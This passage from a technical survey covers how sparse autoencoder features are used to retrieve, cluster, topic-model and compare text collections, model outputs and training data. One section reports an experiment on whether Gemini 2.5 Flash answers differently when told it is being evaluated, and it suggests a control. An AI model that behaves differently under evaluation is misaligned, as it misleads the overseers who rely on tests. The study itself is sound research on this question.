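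Only features active in both the query $q$ and the document $d$ add to the sum, so the largest products show which features put a document at the top. During training, a second loss term pulls questions towards their relevant documents, because good reconstruction alone doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

*Xetrieval* (2026) ranks documents with an existing dense search system and uses features to explain the matches. It trains one SAE on the embeddings of both queries and documents, so that a single set of labels can describe what a query and a document have in common. Clavié and colleagues move closer to ordinary search by using the features as a vocabulary for BM25.

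None of these methods needs to match a query to feature labels, so a bad label can make an explanation worse without changing the ranking. But they are better at finding texts about a subject than texts written in a certain way. A query that describes a repetitive loop isn't itself repetitive, so its features would probably retrieve texts that discuss loops rather than texts that repeat themselves.

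### Grouping documents by a chosen aspect

Clustering needs no query. It sorts documents into groups by similarity, and most of the outcome depends on what counts as similar. Jiang and colleagues record only whether each feature is present in a document and compare documents by Jaccard similarity. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features present in two documents,

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

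One way to cluster documents by feature is to score the similarity of each pair, dividing the number of features they share by the number present in at least one of them. Spectral clustering then treats the documents as a network, with stronger links between more similar ones, and divides it where the links are weak.

To group documents by one aspect, such as tone, they first discard every feature whose label isn't close to a key phrase for that aspect. Three invented solutions to math problems show the effect:

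| Solution | Features for subject | Feature for manner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | money, shopping, discounts | "first" and "then" |
| 2 | money, shopping, discounts | "so" and "since" |
| 3 | distance, speed, time | "first" and "then" |

Solutions 1 and 2 share three out of five features, a similarity of 0.6, while solutions 1 and 3 share one out of seven, or 0.14. Comparing only the features for manner changes the similarity to 0 for solutions 1 and 2 and to 1 for solutions 1 and 3. Subject usually has the most influence on similarity because a text activates many features for it.

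Jiang and colleagues tested this on 960 generated news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, writing style and whether they dealt with the past, present or future. Filtered features separated the paragraphs by each of these four aspects. Dense embeddings still grouped them by topic, even when the embeddings came from a model designed to follow instructions about what to focus on.

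They then clustered 1,000 solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". Real collections have no correct grouping to compare with, so a language model wrote a description of each group, and an LLM judge assigned every solution to a group from the descriptions alone. Accuracy is the share of a group's solutions that the judge assigned to that group. With three groups, random guessing would give about 0.33.

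| Method | Groups, with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense embeddings | Time, distance and speed (0.417); costs and purchases (0.938); counting objects (0.981) |
| Dense embeddings with an instruction | Time and duration (0.515); money (0.978); counting objects (0.879) |
| Filtered features | "First" and "then" (0.753); "so" and "since" (0.548); direct working (0.731) |

Dense embeddings grouped the solutions by the problem's subject, even when the instruction specified reasoning style, while the features grouped them by how they were written. The feature-based groups were mostly less distinct, and the judge moved almost half of the "so" and "since" solutions to other groups. This is not surprising, since one solution can easily use "first", "then" and "so". Judging by the examples, the feature-based groups also differ more in wording than in mathematical strategy.

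A further test checked whether dense embeddings could have found the same groups. It compared how close together each group's documents are in the dense embedding space with a random set of the same size. The dense groups were 16 to 46 standard deviations tighter than random sets, while the feature groups were only 2 to 4 standard deviations tighter. Dense embeddings would therefore be unlikely to find the feature groups based on wording.

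Results on film descriptions were weaker. Jiang and colleagues filtered for features about how characters are described and got five groups. The judge recovered them with accuracies from 0.171 to 0.714, compared with about 0.2 by chance. The group with the lowest accuracy was "a group of people uniting for a common purpose", which describes many films.

The method failed on tweets that people had already sorted by sentiment or emotion. Neither dense embeddings nor features reproduced the known groups, and the researchers found no key phrases that worked. Jaccard similarity counts every feature equally, so the result depends on how many features the dictionary has for each idea. The Llama SAE, for example, has 537 features labeled "Offensive request from the user". If a dictionary has many features for sadness and few for surprise, clustering may separate kinds of sadness before it separates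 sadness from surprise.

The dictionary's origin in chat can also affect the descriptions. When Jiang and colleagues divided the Pile into 50 groups, one was described as "Abbreviated or Incomplete User Input", which better suits chatbot logs. The judge assigned none of that group's texts back to it. Another group, "Zoological Species Descriptions", had perfect accuracy. Across the collections, feature groups were about as accurate overall as dense ones but varied more, so each group needs its own check.

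### Topics made of words and topics made of features

Clustering puts each document in one group, but a news story about a lawsuit over a baseball stadium belongs to both law and sport. Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), published by Blei and colleagues in 2003, allows for such mixtures. It assumes that every document is a blend of topics and that every topic is a list of words with probabilities. To produce each word of a document, the model first picks a topic from the document's blend and then picks a word from that topic. The probability of word $w$ in document $d$ is therefore

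$$P(w\mid d)=\sum_{k}\theta_{d,k}\,\beta_{k,w}$$

where $\theta_{d,k}$ is the share of topic $k$ in the document and $\beta_{k,w}$ is the probability of the word within that topic. If a story is 70% baseball and "pitcher" makes up 2% of the words in the baseball topic and none elsewhere, the formula gives it a probability of 1.4%. Fitting the model works backwards from the word counts to the topics and blends that best account for them. The user chooses the number of topics and has to work out what each one means from its most probable words.

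Zheng and colleagues build topic models from features instead of words. Their Mechanistic Topic Models count the tokens on which each feature fires strongly and treat these counts as word counts. The team used an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with about 16,000 features, and first had a language model remove features irrelevant to topics, such as those for grammar. Each topic is a ranked list of feature labels, which a language model can condense into a sentence.

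For example, LDA on words and LDA on features both gave Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being Brought from Africa to America" a religious topic. The word model's other topics for the poem were broad poetic themes, while the feature model added one on history and civic life and one on race and cultural identity.

However, many features can fire on a single token, whereas each position in a text holds only one word. LDA treats features like words, as if only one could fill each position. Zheng and colleagues accept this mismatch in their simplest version so that they can use existing LDA software. Their second version gives each feature its own chance of firing on every token. The third clusters documents, as the word-based tool BERTopic does.

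An LLM judge compared topics made of words with topics made of labels. It was given a document and the topics that two models had assigned to it, and asked which topics captured the document better. Across eight collections, with topics presented both as raw lists and as one-sentence summaries, a feature model ranked first in 14 of 16 cases. Feature models also beat their word-based counterparts in 42 of 48 pairings. Their lead was largest on short comments, poems and stories, where it corresponds to winning about three comparisons in four.

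The main exception was a collection of US congressional bill summaries, where all three word models won when raw lists were used. Zheng and colleagues suggest that exact keywords described a bill better than general labels did. A judge might also prefer phrases to lists of words. The topic summaries partly control for that preference, and the feature models' advantage mostly survived. In a study with 68 people on Wikipedia articles and poems, feature models came first in three of four cases, and people's rankings broadly agreed with the judge's.

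Results were mixed on an older measure of how closely the items in a topic are related. BERTopic often did better on ordinary collections, and feature models did better on the poems and stories. Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the feature topics were new or just old ones with better names. On the bills and the Wikipedia articles, more than 70% of the feature topics were spread over the documents much like some word topic (a correlation of at least 0.5). On poems and short emotional comments, almost none were. Features may therefore add little to a survey of legislation, but they give a different set of topics for poetry.

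### The argument that an SAE is already a topic model

Girrbach and Akata, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that there is no need to run LDA on top of the features, because an SAE trained on document embeddings is a topic model in its own right. They start from a version of LDA for embeddings. In place of words, it adds up many small vectors, each pointing in the direction of one topic. After some simplification, a document's embedding is

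$$\mathbf{x}=W\mathbf{a}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon},\qquad a_k\ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one topic, $a_k$ is the total strength of topic $k$ in the document, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is random noise. They then look for the most probable strengths $\mathbf{a}$ given the embedding. Noise with a normal distribution and variance $\sigma^2$ makes large errors unlikely, which gives a squared-error term. They also assume that high total strength is exponentially less likely than low total strength, which gives a penalty on the sum. The most probable $\mathbf{a}$ is the one that minimises

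$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|\mathbf{x}-W\mathbf{a}\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_k a_k$$

Apart from scaling, this is the SAE loss with an L1 penalty, where the topic directions form the decoder. The L1 penalty, which engineers added to keep features sparse, corresponds to an assumption about how documents combine topics.

The result depends on three assumptions: contributions are numerous and small, each topic has one fixed direction, and the strengths of different topics are independent. The third assumption is doubtful for real features, since the Golden Gate Bridge feature rarely fires without the landmarks feature. The derivation also treats one parameter as large at an early step but sets it to 1 at the end, so the match is exact only for the simplified model. Still, the result gives a reason to read a document's active features together, as parts of a mixture, and not to expect each one to be a clean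 concept that controls the model.

An SAE has far too many features to use each one as a topic. Girrbach and Akata learn a word distribution for each feature, then merge features with similar words into as many topics as the user wants. Changing the number of topics requires only a new merge, not retraining. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* instead uses which features fire together to find "feature families" of related concepts.

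Girrbach and Akata tested topics from five text collections by giving a language model five words from one topic and one word from another, and asking it to pick out the intruder. Guessing at random would be right about 17% of the time. With 50 topics, accuracy was 54% for the merged features and 45% for the best of eight other topic models. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%. These results show that the words within a topic are related, but not that the topics suit a researcher's question. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that a feature's strength doesn't always match the importance of its topic, and that embeddings also reflect sentiment, style and document length.

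They also tried the method on 177,897 Japanese woodblock prints, using captions written by a vision model. Domestic scenes were most common between 1780 and 1804 and declined afterwards, while landscapes and buildings became much more common in the twentieth century. Because the SAE processed only the captions, the survey could not detect anything in a print that the vision model had missed.

### Features that sort well and features that have names

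Merging features back into word lists loses their labels, which were the reason for using them. Joh and Yu's MonoTM, from September 2026, keeps the labels but uses different features to sort documents than to name topics.

Joh and Yu first tested the sorting alone. They trained SAEs on the document embeddings of three collections with known categories, then ran LDA on feature activations instead of word counts. They set the number of topics to the number of categories, matched topics to categories one to one, and measured the agreement with two F1 scores. Micro F1 pools all the decisions, so large categories dominate it, while macro F1 averages the scores for each category, so rare and common categories count equally.

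| Collection | Score | LDA on words | Best neural topic model | LDA on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (Usenet posts) | Micro F1 | 0.367 | 0.577 | 0.677 |
| | Macro F1 | 0.352 | 0.537 | 0.649 |
| Web of Science (abstracts) | Micro F1 | 0.515 | 0.551 | 0.575 |
| | Macro F1 | 0.470 | 0.520 | 0.545 |
| Reuters (news stories) | Micro F1 | 0.345 | 0.254 | 0.319 |
| | Macro F1 | 0.202 | 0.173 | 0.209 |

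On the Usenet posts, using features put 68% of documents in the right category, compared with 37% using words. The gain on the abstracts was much smaller. On Reuters, where stories can belong to several of 47 categories and some categories are far larger than others, LDA on words had the higher Micro F1, while features had the higher Macro F1 by less than 0.01. Joh and Yu suggest that features help with rare categories whose vocabulary differs from that of the common ones, but the difference in Macro F1 is too small to show this.

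The feature scores are averages over a range of 12 SAE settings, which is fairer than reporting only the best setting. However, Joh and Yu picked that range after seeing which settings sorted well. The range did reasonably well on all three of their collections, but someone with an unlabelled collection can't check whether it suits their documents.

The settings that produced the most nameable features did not sort documents best. In the Usenet comparison described earlier, using 32 active features per document instead of 8 raised Micro F1 from 0.56 to 0.66, but far fewer labels passed the check. When Joh and Yu removed every feature that failed the check and ran LDA again, sorting generally got worse, which suggests that the unnamed features had helped. Sorting got worse still as they made the check stricter.

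A feature can help sort documents even if the feature has no label. LDA can use a feature that fires mostly in posts about motorcycles, for example, even when nobody can say in eight words what those posts have in common. This works because a topic model can pool weak evidence from hundreds of features, whereas a label has to predict whether one feature fires in each document.

MonoTM therefore works in three stages:

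1. Run LDA on all the features of an SAE with many active features per document. This fixes the blend of topics $\theta_{d,t}$ for every document.
2. Take a second SAE with fewer active features, and keep only features that fire in at least 30 documents and whose labels score an F1 of at least 0.8. Multiply each activation by its label's score to get a weight $c_{d,f}$.
3. With the blends held fixed, find the probabilities $\beta_{t,f}$ of the named features in each topic that make the following sum as large as possible:

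$$\sum_{d}\sum_{f} c_{d,f}\,\log\Big(\sum_{t}\theta_{d,t}\,\beta_{t,f}\Big)$$

The features with the highest probabilities in a topic describe it. For the topic that matched a newsgroup on politics, keyword methods led to the name "Gun rights", while MonoTM led to "American culture wars", which also covers the posts about sexuality and civil liberties. For a Reuters topic on crude oil, a language model given sample stories produced "Ecuador oil crisis", and MonoTM gave "OPEC oil market". These are chosen examples, and Joh and Yu did not have readers rate the names.

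They checked whether the strict filter hides important subjects. For the rejected features most strongly tied to a topic, they looked for an accepted feature in the same topic that fired on similar documents. They usually found a close match in the Usenet posts and the abstracts. The matches were less close in Reuters, but 71% of the rejected features there had labels about format, register or numbers, such as the conventions of financial reports. That percentage is only a rough guide, because the features were sorted by keywords in labels that had already failed the check.

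The topic names come from a different SAE than the one used for sorting, so they describe the documents in a topic but don't explain why LDA put them there. To find out why a particular letter falls under "trade disputes", a historian would have to go back to the features of the first SAE, most of which have no reliable label.

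## How do features show what sets two collections apart and what occurs together?

Topics and clusters describe a single collection. A researcher may instead want to know how one collection differs from another, such as how a new chatbot's replies differ from those of its predecessor. With features, the first step is a subtraction. If $f_i^A$ and $f_i^B$ are the frequencies of feature $i$ in two collections, the difference is

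$$\Delta_i = f_i^{A}-f_i^{B}$$

Suppose a feature for hedging fires in 300 of 1,000 replies from chatbot A and in 120 of 1,000 from chatbot B. The difference is 18 percentage points, and sorting all features by this number puts the largest differences first. Jiang and colleagues extend the rule to many collections by comparing a target with whichever other collection has the feature most often:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{target}}-\max_{k} f_i^{(k)}$$

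If chatbot C hedges in 280 replies, the difference for A falls from 18 points to 2, because hedging no longer sets A apart. The rule is less useful for finding something that A alone lacks, because a large negative value could mean that every other chatbot has the feature or that only one does.

### From a difference to a checked claim

A sorted list of features is hard to use directly, because several features may respond to the same habit and some labels are wrong. Jiang and colleagues therefore pass it to a language model, mostly Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three steps:

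1. The model relabels up to 200 features with the largest differences, using texts from the collections under study.
2. It reads the new labels with examples, drops features whose label doesn't fit the marked words, and merges the rest into at most ten hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes a property that a reply can have.
3. An LLM judge reads every reply and decides whether it has the property. The reported gap is the difference between the two shares of "yes" answers.

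The features narrow down where to look, but a language model supplies the wording and the final percentages. A reported gap of 20 percentage points therefore doesn't mean that any feature's frequency differs by 20 points.

The researchers count a hypothesis as valid if the judge finds a gap of more than one percentage point. This is a low bar with 1,000 replies per model, because chance alone typically produces a gap of almost two percentage points for a property present in a fifth of the replies.

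### Tests with known differences

Jiang and colleagues first tried the subtraction on collections whose differences they knew. They compared film descriptions from one genre with 500 from other genres, and chatbot replies in 13 tones with ordinary replies. GPT-5 then scored how well the top five features matched the right answer, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related idea and 0 otherwise. Scores averaged 0.75 for film genres and 0.80 for tones.

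This test shows the features' contribution most clearly because it used their ready-made labels without a summariser. For the casual tone, one top feature was "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns", which counted as a full match. For romance films, one was "Will they/won't they writing tropes", which counted as related. A feature about developing a creative scenario came up for musicals and scored zero. The scoring was fairly generous, since GPT-5's instructions counted "sports team recruiting new members" as a match for "sports".

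As a baseline, the researchers gave GPT-5 both collections and asked it to describe the main difference in a sentence. GPT-5, which also graded its own answers, scored 0.90 on films and 0.78 on tones. It did better than the Llama features on films and about as well on tones. Features from the smaller Gemma 2 2B model did notably worse than the Llama features on both films and tones.

### Grok-4 and nine other models

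The researchers then compared models whose differences they did not know. They collected replies to the same 1,000 chat prompts from ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, and looked for what was distinctive about three of them. Each gap below is the model's lead, in percentage points, over the model that came second for that property, according to the judge.

| Model | Property of its replies | Gap | Second model |
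|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Offers further help or interaction | 46.3 | GPT-5 |
| Grok-4 | Asks for more context, with phrases like "let me know" | 45.6 | GPT-5 |
| Grok-4 | Concedes that it may have misunderstood the request | 19.3 | Qwen3-235B (thinking) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Presents information in tables | 38.1 | Qwen3-235B (thinking) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Contains corrupted characters | 35.4 | Qwen3-235B (thinking) |
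| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens with "Of course!", "Certainly!" or similar | 50.9 | Qwen3-235B |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than the other models. In their example, a riddle describes eggs in a carton and then asks how many have left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle mentions no basket, answered it under different interpretations and asked for more context. The third row is probably the best measure of this behavior. The second row may be inflated because "let me know" also appears in routine closing lines.

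The corrupted characters may come from how the replies were saved rather than from GPT-OSS itself. The feature difference isn't enough to determine which, but it gives the researcher a reason to check the files.

For comparison, the researchers had a language model read the replies to each prompt side by side and note the differences, then either summarised or clustered its notes. The clustered notes also showed Grok-4's invitations to continue (a gap of 46.1 points) and GPT-OSS's tables (34.6 points). Direct reading also found GPT-OSS's "TL;DR" summaries (about 17 points) and Gemini's extended analogies (8 points), which are not among the hypotheses from features, but it missed the corrupted characters.

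Overall, the hypotheses from features had larger average gaps and cost less to produce. They also passed the judge's check more often than the other method's hypotheses when many models were involved, and about equally often when only two collections were compared.

One of those pairs shows how much the wording of a description matters. LLaVA-Next is a text-and-image model whose language part is a further-trained Vicuna-7B. Its replies sometimes contain stray remarks about "nobody" or "everybody". Jiang and colleagues call these "nonsensical artifacts" in one place, with a gap of 8.6 points, and appeals to common knowledge in their full list, with a gap of 15.9. Both descriptions seem to refer to the same habit, but a reader of only the second would think that LLaVA-Next had picked up a style of argument.

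### Telling a model that it is being evaluated

Safety researchers want to know whether models behave differently when they appear to be under test. Jiang and colleagues gave 2,000 programming problems to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without the notice "[You are being evaluated]". With the notice, the share of replies that explicitly stated the problem's aim rose by 23.4 percentage points, the share that gave a structured, step-by-step analysis rose by 22.3, and the share that reconsidered the problem's meaning rose by 18.7.

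These changes are large, but the idea of evaluation may not have caused them. The researchers also tried the notice "[You are being deployed in production]", which changed the replies in much the same direction. Compared with no notice, the share of replies that broke the problem into steps rose by 18.2 points, and the share that stated a plan rose by 17.1 points. Perhaps any official-sounding notice in brackets makes the model more formal. To test this, a researcher could add a neutral notice as a control and compare the "evaluated" replies directly with the "deployed" ones.

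Some of the hypotheses are also more about wording than behavior. For example, replies under the evaluation notice more often use "The" to introduce a problem statement (18.8 points), probably because they more often begin with phrases such as "The problem asks us to". A feature can detect that wording, but a reader has to connect it to the finding about stated aims. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model for summarising and judging, also wrote the replies in this experiment, so any blind spot it has could affect every step.

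### How to measure whether two features occur together

Frequencies treat each feature separately. They can't reveal, for example, that the offensive comments in a collection are mostly about religion. For this, Jiang and colleagues compare how often two features fire in the same document with how often they would do so by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of that ratio, and dividing it by its largest possible value gives the normalised version, NPMI:

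$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)} \qquad \mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of documents in which feature $i$ fires, and $P(i,j)$ is the share in which features $i$ and $j$ both fire. NPMI is 1 if the two features always fire together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never fire together.

Take 1,000 documents, with one feature in 50, another in 40 and both in 30. The shares are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. Chance would put both features in $0.05 \times 0.04 = 0.002$ of the documents, or two documents, so they meet 15 times as often as expected. Then

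$$\mathrm{NPMI}=\frac{\log 15}{-\log 0.03}=\frac{2.71}{3.51}\approx 0.77$$

The researchers also considered a simpler measure, the share of one feature's documents that also contain the other. They calculated this in both directions and used the larger share. This measure is easier to explain and can support a claim such as "most comments about this group are offensive", but it ignores how common each feature is, as the third row below shows.

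| First feature | Second feature | Both | Larger share | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 documents | 40 documents | 30 | 75% | 0.77 |
| 50 | 40 | 2 | 5% | 0 |
| 900 | 40 | 36 | 90% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

A feature that fires in 900 of 1,000 documents will appear beside almost every other feature. NPMI corrects for that, but it gives a perfect score to two features that each fire only once, in the same document, as the last row shows. A search therefore also needs a minimum frequency.

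### Removing the obvious pairs

A dictionary of 65,536 features has about two billion pairs, and most of the strongly linked ones are uninteresting. For example, a feature for dogs and one for pets will often fire in the same documents. To remove such pairs, Jiang and colleagues turn the labels into dense embeddings and keep only pairs with high NPMI and low label similarity. In one search, they required an NPMI above 0.6 and a similarity below 0.2.

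They also have a language model discard features whose labels describe only grammar or formatting. Finally, they can remove pairs of features that mostly fire on the same or neighboring tokens, because both may be responding to the same word despite their different labels.

At this stage NPMI is computed from the features alone, but the filter depends entirely on their labels. A wrong label can make an obvious pair look surprising or hide a real finding. For example, if a feature for insults were mislabeled "remarks about women", its link to a feature for women would look obvious, and the filter would remove it.

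### Planted correlations

Jiang and colleagues tested this search by adding generated texts to 990 texts from the Pile. The generated texts included the ten Croatian texts full of emojis mentioned earlier. Others combined the rules of baseball with slang, or conservative economic opinions with an academic tone. With the Llama features, the search recovered feature pairs for these combinations. A language model that read the same texts and listed correlations found them only on some attempts. Reshuffling the documents could change its answer even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to make output as repeatable as possible.

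In a larger test, the language model read 10,000 texts in batches of 1,000. When planted texts made up 1% of the collection, it found the link between baseball and slang in all ten batches, but the link between Croatian and emojis in only one. At 0.2%, it succeeded in one of 40 attempts across all the planted links.

The researchers counted a co-occurrence as "recovered" if any of the pairs that passed the filters had labels with suitable keywords, such as "Slavic" in one and "emoji" in the other. For economic opinions, the words "business" and "formal" were enough. The researchers knew what to look for, whereas someone exploring a new collection would have to spot the relevant pair in a long list of candidates.

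### Offensive comments and traces of Stack Exchange

Jiang and colleagues next searched 5,000 comments from CivilComments, a set of internet comments that people had rated for toxicity. Features for offensive language often fired in the same comments as features for race, gender and religion. They then restated these links in terms of broader concepts and used an LLM to check the comments for each concept. This check confirmed most of the links.

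This second check matters because a feature labelled "offensive language" may respond to mentions of certain groups. It would then fire alongside a feature for race even in polite comments. A judge that checks the comment for each concept can catch some of these errors, unless it also tends to label comments offensive when they mention a group.

In the Pile, question-and-answer features occurred with software features, and biography features with category features. When the researchers read the texts, they found that the first pair came from discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the second from Wikipedia articles that end with a list of categories. Stack Exchange and Wikipedia are both major sources of the Pile, so these pairs partly reveal how the collection was assembled.

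To measure how reliable such pairs are, the researchers had a model relabel both features and a judge check 1,000 of the texts for each property, then recalculated NPMI from the judge's answers. Pairs from the feature search generally scored higher than pairs chosen at random, proposed by a language model, or taken from a topic model that allows for correlated topics. But the language model, without using features, also found the most visible pattern in the Pile, which is that texts about software development tend to have a question-and-answer format. That link scored 0.83.

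### Five generations of OpenAI models

The first of two longer case studies is about how OpenAI's models changed from GPT-3.5 Turbo through GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. Jiang and colleagues collected replies from all five to 1,000 chat prompts and kept only the features that became more frequent with each new model. They ranked these by the increase in frequency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. A language model then relabeled the top 50, and a judge checked the new descriptions against the replies.

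Requiring a feature's frequency to rise at every step still lets many features through by chance. If the five frequencies came in random order, one feature in 120 would rise at every step, or about 550 in the whole dictionary. Ranking by the size of the rise moves most of these chance results down the list, but it doesn't correct for any growth in the length of replies.

Four trends passed the judge's check:

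- more explanations that acknowledge trade-offs, conditions or criticisms;
- more offers of help tailored to the user, which began with GPT-4.1;
- more list-like layouts;
- more compound words with hyphens.

The language model relabelled each feature by comparing 20 replies from GPT-5 in which the feature fired with 20 from GPT-3.5 in which it didn't. The new label could therefore describe any general difference between GPT-5 and GPT-3.5, even one the feature doesn't respond to. The trends can still be real, because the judge measured them in the replies of all five models. The features served mainly to select examples for the language model to compare.

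The researchers also looked for changes that depend on the prompt. For each model, they calculated NPMI between features of the prompts and features of the replies, and kept pairs whose NPMI rose with every model generation. Both features had to be reasonably common, and the NPMI had to exceed 0.5 for at least one model. This left about 70 pairs.

They picked one of these largely because it interested them. The prompt feature's label was about keeping a character's voice in role-play, and the reply feature's label was "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena". After relabelling, the reply feature's label described replies that give objects and settings a will of their own. The hypothesis became that newer models personify objects more when playing a role.

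To test it, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 185 role-play prompts, collected replies from all five models and had a judge check them for personification. Personification became more common over the generations, and GPT-5 used it almost every time. Using new prompts makes this a stronger test than rechecking the original replies. However, the researchers told GPT-4o to write prompts that encourage immersive storytelling, so the rates may be lower for plainer requests. They also did not test the other pairs in this way.

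### "I hope it is correct"

The second case study starts from training data. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1, along with its training data and code. In the first stage of this training, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example replies to a large set of prompts.

Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 of these examples and looked for links between features of the prompts and features of the replies. Features for math, lists and LaTeX (a system for typesetting formulas) in the prompts tended to occur with features for "hope" in the replies. Math problems have no obvious connection to hope, so the researchers read the examples and found that many of the solutions ended with "I hope it is correct".

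People found the phrase after the features had supplied an odd pair of labels. A language model that read the same data in batches proposed 100 correlations, but not this one. The published sample of its answers consists of unsurprising links, such as a request for a translation followed by a translation.

The pattern was common. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found the same phrase linked to two-part math problems in more than 100,000 of about 940,000 training examples. A sample of 10,000 would contain over 1,000 such examples. Counting the most common closing sentences would probably have revealed the phrase too, but a count alone would not have connected it to a type of prompt.

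Jiang and colleagues next asked whether the model had learned the habit, and what triggered it. They compared parts of the dataset and identified five properties of prompts that might trigger the phrase. They then had a language model write new math and programming problems that varied these properties. The problems had numbered parts, a single part, or a single part with its information in a list. Some featured a named character, some an unnamed one, and some nobody.

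Tülu 3 had learned to add the phrase. It tended to do so when a problem had several parts and a character, even if the problem was about programming, and did so less often when a problem had a single part and no character. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same base model, never used the phrase. The new prompts were essential because the correlation in the data could not show which of the overlapping properties led the model to add the phrase.

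Jiang and colleagues traced the phrase to a formatting instruction in the Tülu 3 report, which the developers had given to the model that generated the data. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) also tells a model to end its answers to math problems with a "Final Answer" line and the same sentence. The role of characters probably has a similar origin, since several of the Tülu 3 math datasets have "personas" in their names. It is unclear whether the developers wanted Tülu 3 to pick up the phrase.

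Murray and colleagues provide the causal evidence. They found the phrase in the replies to 93% of prompts with parts marked "1." and "2." They trained models on varying numbers of these examples, with the phrase left in or removed. Models that never saw the phrase in this stage of training never used it, so it did not come from the earlier training on general text. Adding more examples without the phrase also changed how often a model produced it.

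They found the phrase a different way. A language model wrote ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every reply, and software grouped the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. Given an odd reply from the finished model, their tool finds training replies with similar descriptions and counts how many came from each kind of prompt. Their method needs no SAE, but someone has to notice an odd reply first, whereas Jiang and colleagues started from the data and didn't need one.

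The phrase "I hope it is correct" is harmless, but similar accidental patterns can do harm. One math dataset in the Tülu 3 mix has LaTeX in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other math sets, and 65% of its replies use the Python library sympy. Tülu 3 cannot run Python and sometimes invents the library's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary math questions without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50% more often and got fewer answers right. A feature search could find a link like this one, between LaTeX in prompts and Python in replies, before training, though nobody in these two studies tried that.

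### What benchmarks leave out

The same kind of comparison can show what a collection lacks. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, applied it to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to test models. They measured how strongly each feature is active in a benchmark, rather than the share of questions in which it fires. For each question $d$ in benchmark $b$, they took the mean activation $\bar z_{d,i}$ of feature $i$ over all tokens. The coverage of the feature is its total, divided by the average total for all $M$ features:

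$$\text{coverage}(b,i)=\frac{\sum_{d\in b}\bar z_{d,i}}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{d\in b}\bar z_{d,j}}$$

A coverage of 1 means the feature is as active as the average feature. Dividing by the average makes benchmarks of different sizes comparable, but it doesn't put features on a common scale. A feature whose activations are always small will seem poorly covered even if it fires in many questions. Measuring how often each feature fires would avoid this problem.

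Researchers used Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B to examine ten benchmarks for facts, math, reasoning, ethics and bias. The benchmarks covered the SAE's features very unevenly. One of the ten best-covered features was about English Premier League football, especially the Manchester teams, while 314 features were practically absent from all ten benchmarks. Several of the absent features were about an assistant explaining its limits or asking for more information, and others were about legal matters such as regulatory compliance.

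The method may explain some of this gap. Bohacek and colleagues computed coverage from the questions, but a feature for an assistant explaining itself would mostly fire on replies. The gap in legal features is more convincing, because a question can easily be about regulation.

All but one of the ten benchmarks missed at least 30% of the features, but a single benchmark should not cover everything. A math test, for example, doesn't have to include football. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the labels of the missing features and pick out those within each benchmark's purpose. AGI Eval, which uses reasoning questions, lacked a feature for the "thorough and objective assessment of evidence". Social IQA, a test of social reasoning, lacked one for instructions about how someone should behave. The researchers measured these absences using the features, but relied on Gemini's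 judgment of the labels to decide which ones mattered.

The scores hardly changed when the researchers repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the questions. When they switched to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the broad themes were similar but the individual features did not match one to one. Reporting that a benchmark underrepresents a subject is therefore safer than reporting that it lacks a particular feature, such as feature 33,456.

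Compilation and computer security were among the least covered subjects in SWE-Bench, a test in which models fix faults in real software. This result has support from outside the method, since the benchmark draws its problems from twelve software projects, none of which is a compiler or a security tool.

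## When is a link between a feature and an outcome more than chance?

In many studies, each text comes with an outcome, such as the clicks on a headline, the star rating of a review or the party of a speaker. The researcher wants to know which properties of the text are linked to that outcome. An SAE supplies thousands of candidate features, and some of them will correlate with any outcome by chance.

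### Finding hypotheses in one set of texts and testing them in another

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, designed HypotheSAEs to propose such links and then test them on texts that played no part in finding them. The method has four steps:

1. Turn each text into a dense embedding of 1,536 numbers and train a small SAE on the embeddings.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from all the features, with a penalty that sets most of their weights to exactly zero. Adjust the penalty until a chosen number of features remains, usually 20.
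3. Show GPT-4o ten texts on which a feature fires strongly and ten on which it fires weakly, and ask what sets them apart. Do this three times and keep the label that best predicts where the feature fires.
4. Have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, check held-out texts for each labeled concept, and test whether its answers predict the outcome.

The regression in step 2 (the lasso) finds the weights $\boldsymbol\beta$ that minimise

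$$\frac{1}{N}\|\mathbf{y}-Z\boldsymbol\beta\|_2^2+\lambda\|\boldsymbol\beta\|_1$$

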